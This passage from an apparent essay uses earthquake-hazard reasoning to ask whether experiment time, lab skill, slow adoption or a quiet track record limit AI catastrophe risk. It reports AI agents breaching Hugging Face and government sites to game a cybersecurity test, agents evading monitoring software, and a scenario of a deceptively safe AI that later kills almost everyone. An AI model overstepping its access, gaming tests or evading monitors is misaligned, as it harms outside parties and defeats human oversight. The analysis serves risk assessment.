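Those methods work in fields where software can check a candidate solution with little compute, often immediately. Zitnik contrasts these fields with biology and medicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. If a dangerous advance requires many such tests, even a very capable AI might have to wait for the results.

Some evidence suggests that scientists are already waiting on physical experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that surveyed 637 scientists. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have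 attracted frequent AI users.

Suppose a project takes ten years, six for experiments and four for planning and analysis. An AI that did the planning and analysis instantly would cut the total to six years. If the experiments stayed the same, the project would go at most about 1.7 times as fast, however capable the AI was.

The best reply is that the number of experiments, and how many run at once, need not stay the same. An AI that chose experiments well enough to need half as many would cut the project to three years, and a laboratory could also run more of them in parallel. Current models are not very good at choosing experiments. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can design experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories, and the best model averaged below 50 out of 100. The most common experimental error of one leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, was accepting an explanation without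 running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. Low scores like these mean that AI wastes experiments today and that better models could save many.

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories could automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals was much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

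Some experiments have a minimum duration. Cells take time to divide, and observing a drug's effect after five years takes five years. But no one has shown how many such experiments a given advance requires. Some delays also come from the standard of proof. Companies run long clinical trials partly to show that a medicine is safe, which someone intending harm would not need to do. Attacks on computer systems may need no slow experiments. The time experiments take is therefore a firm limit on particular steps, but for most projects that contain those steps, it shows only that progress has been slow so far.

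### Hands-on skill and materials

Experiments also require someone with the skill to carry them out. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced biologist knows, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample free of contamination. If AI cannot pass on this knowledge, it may do little to help an untrained person misuse biology, even if it answers questions well.

AI already does very well on questions alone. A researcher writing for METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI outperformed novices without it on seven of eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

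The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. They spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

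The small number of successes makes the comparison weak. The team calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect of those models on novices, but not against a moderate one.

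Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that novices lacked skills that are easier to show than to describe. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found another cause. In one task, participants had to choose components and a method before starting the hands-on work. AI should have been able to help with this choice, but it often gave wrong advice.

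| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right components, which implied that about one in five of them succeeded. Based on the notebooks, the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who avoided the early mistakes may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential errors, so part of the barrier seen in 2025 is already gone.

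Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience is weak protection against misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. Machines may also replace some of the skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote a DNA assembly protocol and ran it successfully on a liquid-handling robot. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Such automation reduces the need for human skill and shifts it to other tasks, but does not remove it. People still built AutoDNA, prepared and restocked its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals.

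Materials are a physical requirement because advice alone cannot produce them. How hard they are to get depends on suppliers, laws and screening, which people can tighten or relax. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not test whether participants could acquire materials, so their trial does not show how much protection the difficulty of getting them provides.

A lack of hands-on skill also limits how many people could cause harm more than how much harm each could do, since trained biologists already have the skill. In terms of an earthquake hazard curve, the barrier lowers the rate of harmful events without capping their severity. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and encouraged twice as many people to try, there would be 2.8 times as many successes, even though each person's chance of success rose only modestly.

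### How quickly do people and institutions change?

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, which computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, people take decades to start using a new technology after its invention. A capable model changes little until organisations have rebuilt their work around it, and many have good reasons to be careful.

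Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the core of this argument but expect AI to improve quickly. They think how quickly AI transforms society will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They then ask how regulators and researchers could make drug testing faster. Since the argument's main proponents hope to reduce this bottleneck, it should not be assumed to be a permanent limit.

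Adoption can also be fast where few rules restrict it. In the survey of 637 scientists, 47% said they used AI intensively in their research and another 31% said they used it frequently, though recruiting online may have inflated both figures. AI companies have adopted their own models especially quickly, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks does little to slow AI research.

Slow adoption gives the most protection against harms that require institutions to hand over control to AI. If power companies do not let AI run their grids, a faulty model cannot shut those grids down by mistake. This protection lasts only as long as the companies hold back, and competition or a run of good results could lead them to adopt AI. The level of resistance to a technology also does not closely match its danger. Kapoor and colleagues point to public resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer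 than human drivers.

Slow adoption protects much less against deliberate misuse. The average organisation may take ten years to adopt a model, but an attacker has no approval process to wait for and can use it the day it becomes available. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call for society to become more resilient to attacks and accidents, rather than relying on slow adoption to keep people safe.

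### Could AI researchers calculate a worst case?

The table sets the four proposed limits beside the one for ground motion, using the tests that made the seismic calculation credible.

| Limit | Mechanism | Measured strength | Does it cover the worst case? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground motion at Yucca Mountain | Rock yields, and a fault can release only its stored stress | Stress in boreholes, strength in laboratories | Nearly | Several computer codes |
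| Energy for computing | Erasing information takes energy | Physical constants | Not if reversible computing works | Yes for the physics, but not for the room left in software |
| Time for experiments | Living things respond at their own pace | Known for single experiments, not for whole projects | No | Surveys of scientists |
| Hands-on skill | Some knowledge is hard to put into words | One large trial, with a wide range of uncertainty | No | A second team's reanalysis |
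| Adoption | Organisations change slowly | Differs widely between fields | No, since attackers need not wait | Past technologies |

Only the energy limit comes close to passing, and it is too high to be much use. The laboratory trial has the most room to improve, because researchers could design one to look for the worst case. Hong and colleagues took a step toward this by switching off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. But they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

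A trial closer to the Yucca Mountain calculation would use the newest models, participants experienced in using them, automated equipment and more time. If those participants did no better than a group without AI, and a second team replicated the result, the case for a skill limit would be much stronger.

It would also go out of date quickly. The tuff under Yucca Mountain is as strong now as when engineers crushed samples of it, so their measurements still apply. But Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025, and by November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues could already list mistakes from it that newer models no longer made.

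## Is the absence of an AI catastrophe evidence of low hazard?

Researchers who cannot calculate a worst case for AI can still look at its record. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills thousands of people or more. A higher hazard would make this record less likely, just as a higher earthquake hazard makes a precarious rock less likely to still be standing.

A rock's survival is good evidence because geologists know that the rock is fragile, how long it has been fragile, and that earthquakes have struck at roughly the same average rate throughout that time.

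With AI, the thing at risk is society as a whole, and nobody has measured how much misuse or malfunction it can absorb. The absence of a catastrophe so far can put an upper limit on the estimated rate of catastrophes, but it cannot show how often AI does something dangerous, because society may be sturdy enough to have absorbed many such events.

The exposure time is also unclear. Capable chatbots have been in wide use for three or four years, but the models most able to cause a catastrophe are the newest. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so by early December the public had been using it for only about six months. Few people have had the chance to misuse Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted, because Anthropic restricted access to it.

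The hazard has probably not stayed constant either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an irreversible loss of human control over AI, assumes that the danger rises with capability because a more capable model is harder to contain and more likely to have unintended goals. The danger also builds up with every month such a model is in use.

### What can three quiet years rule out?

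If the relevant exposure is three years, the survival formula for rocks gives a probability of exp(−3λ) that no catastrophe occurs, where λ is a constant yearly rate. This probability falls to 5% when λ is about 1, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one catastrophe a year.

If the rate doubles every year, the early years add little evidence. If the rate was *r* in the past year, *r*/2 in the year before and *r*/4 in the year before that, the expected number of catastrophes over the three years is 1.75*r*. Setting this equal to 3 gives a bound of 1.7 for the past year and 3.4 for the coming one. All the bounds double if people would notice only half of the events. People would be unlikely to miss thousands of deaths, but they might not realize that AI had helped cause them.

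| Assumption | Bound on the past year's rate | Bound on the coming year's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, every event noticed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rate doubles yearly, every event noticed | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Constant rate, half of events noticed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rate doubles yearly, half of events noticed | 3.4 | 6.8 |

Even the most worried researchers give estimates far below these bounds. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites the blogger Scott Alexander's estimates of one in five and one in three, with no time frame given. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a figure of 75% for loss of control during a period of full-speed development, taken from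 a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

The next table applies probabilities of this size to a whole decade and gives the chance that its first three years pass quietly.

| Chance of catastrophe in the decade | Three quiet years if the rate is constant | Three quiet years if the rate doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 33% | 89% | 99.7% |
| 75% | 66% | 99% |
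| 99% | 25% | 97% |

If the rate is constant, three years without a catastrophe reject an estimate at the 5% level only if it puts the chance of catastrophe within the decade above 99.99%. Even when they don't reject an estimate, they can lower its probability. Someone who gave equal weight to the 75% estimate and to a negligible hazard should now give the 75% estimate a weight of about 40%. But if the rate doubles every year, the first three years account for less than 1% of the decade's total hazard, and the weights hardly change.

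*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. It examines how strongly 520 independent trials with no harmful output favour a safer model over one that is twice as harmful. If the worse model causes harm once in 100 trials, the safer one is about 14 times as likely to pass. If the worse model causes harm once in 100,000 trials, both are almost certain to pass, so the clean result barely favours the safer one.

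### What has gone wrong so far?

The record contains many AI harms that fall short of catastrophe. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts from Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It also cites a threat report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% in a year. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires them to report only serious cases. But some of the rise may come from wider use of AI and more press attention.

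Counts of reported AI incidents are a poor guide to severity. Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, had reached at least 1697 by September 2026. The entry then on its front page was about a California police officer who had used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), which reviews the evidence for governments, also distinguishes everyday harm from catastrophe. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes its finding that AI is "already causing real-world harm", while further risks "have not yet materialized". According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk from biological and chemical weapons.

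*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses incident data up to the end of August, reaches a similar view. It finds strong evidence that cyberattacks and fraud are causing substantial harm and growing rapidly. For catastrophic risks, it finds "limited real-world exposure" and relies mainly on tests of model capabilities and expert judgement.

The most serious recent incidents involved AI agents acting in ways their developers had not intended. In the September Axios article *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. In the worst, according to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, hundreds of the company's agents worked together and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.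 They were trying to score better on a cybersecurity test.

That breach also shows how quickly a reassuring record can go out of date. The news site TechInformed had said in its headline on Bengio and colleagues' report that AI still could not run reliable cyberattacks from start to finish without humans. The breach happened within months of the report, although one success does not show that AI can run such attacks reliably.

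### Has anything been as fragile as a balanced rock?

Society as a whole may be too robust to show damage from much of what AI does. A better counterpart to a precarious rock would be something that even a moderately dangerous model could damage, such as a poorly defended computer system that capable models can reach. If many such systems had gone untouched over the past year, that would be good evidence that few models or attackers had tried to break into them.

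Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government, according to Mills. These cases are like fallen rocks, and they show that AI agents sometimes break into outside systems. But no one can calculate a rate of break-ins from them without knowing how many equally weak systems the agents could have reached but left alone.

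The incidents under investigation might provide another test. If 30,000 of them had each been an independent chance for a catastrophe, and none had led to one, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be one catastrophe per 10,000 incidents. However, many took place in controlled tests, where a model could do little damage. Like the survival of a rock bolted to its pedestal, the absence of a catastrophe in those tests is little evidence of low hazard.

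Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, have some advantages as a test. Exposure starts on a known date and continues, because release dates are public and developers cannot withdraw the copies already in circulation. Users can also remove many of the safeguards. However, misuse is hard to notice, because someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. If an open model has been available for a year without any known case of a certain serious misuse, and investigators would trace one case in ten to the model, the upper bound is 30 cases a year.

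### Two readings of the quiet record

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes the most explicit case for reassurance. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could keep redesigning itself until it was far more intelligent than people. El Louadi argues that the absence of sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness or uncontrollable, lethal misbehaviour in the 60 years since "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about catastrophe in the near future.

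Sixty years without a catastrophe, at a constant hazard, would give an upper bound of 5% a year, far tighter than three years can. But for most of that time, no machine was remotely capable of what Good described. Counting from 1965 is like dating a balanced rock by when its top emerged from the soil, which may have happened long before the rock became precarious.

El Louadi's argument is stronger when it looks for early signs as well as the catastrophe itself. If catastrophe were close, less severe versions should probably come first, so their absence would be informative even over a short period. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, observes that the problems AI causes are multiplying but none resembles a machine killing everyone. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI does harm now and carries real risks, but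 rejects forecasts of extinction.

Since El Louadi wrote in November 2025, it has become unsafe to cite a lack of early signs as evidence of low hazard, because events resembling those signs have occurred. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had organised themselves on a message board, and other agents have tried to get around the software that monitors them. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is also relevant to self-improvement, although people still direct that work. None of this shows that catastrophe is near.

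People who give high estimates have several reasons to discount the lack of a catastrophe so far. Newer models can do things that the models in use for most of that period could not. Attackers also need time to learn to use new models. If that takes two years, a three-year record includes only one year of capable misuse, and the upper bound on the rate rises from one catastrophe a year to three. Safeguards may also have prevented some harm, in which case the record is a poor guide to the hazard from models without them.

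A model might also behave well until it is strong enough to win. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, the AI appears safe for years, then kills almost everyone in mid-2030. A quiet 2026 therefore doesn't contradict the scenario, although Pinker notes that 2027, the year it gave as most likely, was only weeks away when he wrote.

These replies weaken the case against high estimates but don't support the estimates themselves. A quiet record can't favour a hypothesis over rivals that predict it just as confidently, so the hypothesis needs other support. Its supporters should also name a date by which continued quiet would count against it. If someone gives catastrophe a 50% chance within a year, one quiet year halves the odds of that estimate relative to a negligible hazard. Claims about what AI could do are harder to test. According to Franzen, Anthropic's chief executive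 Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. If that has not happened a year later, it may still have been possible.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Extinction raises a further problem because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, however great the danger was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical frequencies therefore underestimate the risk of disasters that could end humanity. The "shadow" is the set of disasters that people cannot find in their own past, because such a disaster would have prevented them from existing.

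The simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption and survive. The other 50 have an eruption, and five of them survive. Only five of the 55 surviving worlds, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past, so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency in the survivors' history. The deadlier the eruption, the larger this factor. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

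They were writing mainly about natural hazards, but others have applied the idea to human-made ones. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes and criticises the argument that surviving the Cold War is no evidence that nuclear war was unlikely. By the same reasoning, the fact that AI has not caused extinction would be no evidence that it is unlikely to do so.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors' histories do tend to contain too few disasters, but survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel. To see how, suppose humanity has survived 11 periods with exactly one eruption, and compare two possible chances of an eruption in each period.

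| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Survival with exactly one eruption | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Someone who took survival for granted would use only the middle row, which favours the higher chance by about four to one. The full evidence favours the lower chance, which matches the historical frequency, by about 72 to one.

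Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would exist whether or not life on Earth survived. Because she could have seen Earth destroyed, she can treat its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same history should draw the same conclusion. Thomas expects controversy over how the argument assigns probabilities to events that affect how many observers exist. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum essay, also concludes that estimates from past frequency are probably sound, though its author admits there is a high chance of having missed something.

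Researchers can also look for evidence that does not depend on the observers' own survival. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to limit the rate of cosmic events that would destroy them. If such events were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. This limits the rate to less than one event per billion years. Researchers have no comparable set of other civilisations for studying extinction by AI.

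Geologists who study balanced rocks are in the same position as Jill. If an earthquake topples a rock, they are still alive to find it on the ground. Looking only at standing rocks would bias their sample, but this is an ordinary sampling problem that they can reduce by counting fallen rocks too. AI disasters that leave survivors are similar, because someone remains to observe them.

For extinction by AI, the dispute makes little practical difference so far. Three years without extinction give an upper bound of about one a year by Thomas's reasoning, which is too loose to be useful, and no bound if Ćirković and colleagues are right. The disagreement would matter much more after 100 years without extinction, when Thomas's reasoning would give a bound of 3% a year, provided the hazard had stayed constant.

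### Making the record more informative

Better incident reporting would help tighten the bounds within a few years, whereas waiting a century is impractical. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, explains that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

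GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that developers report both near misses and actual harm, including incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its operator, rules about which data developers must keep, and independent investigations of serious cases. With these changes, investigators would notice a larger share of events, and researchers would have more early signs to count. Finding no serious ones would then be more surprising if the hazard were high.

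Researchers could then estimate how many incidents they are missing by comparing two lists compiled separately. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, the other has 150, and 50 appear on both. The second list includes a quarter of the incidents on the first, which suggests that it includes about a quarter of all incidents, or about 600 in total. The two lists together contain 300, so about half of all incidents are on neither list. The estimated total is too low if both lists rely on the same newspapers, because they will tend to miss the same incidents.

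Exposure is easier to measure because developers already know when they released each model and how much people use it. If they published those figures, researchers could calculate a separate incident rate for each generation of models instead of combining several years of very different models into one record.

Security researchers could use decoy computer systems as fragile targets, setting them up with known weaknesses and watching them closely. Unlike with society, they can choose how fragile a decoy is and keep that constant, and they would notice if it failed. Using many decoys could also make up for a short exposure, which matters when a new generation of models arrives every few months. If 1,000 decoys survived for six months, that would be 500 years of combined exposure, and the upper bound would be 0.6% a year for each decoy, assuming that attacks on different decoys are independent.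 If a single capable model would break into all 1,000 at once, they amount to one target watched for six months, and the upper bound is six such attacks a year.
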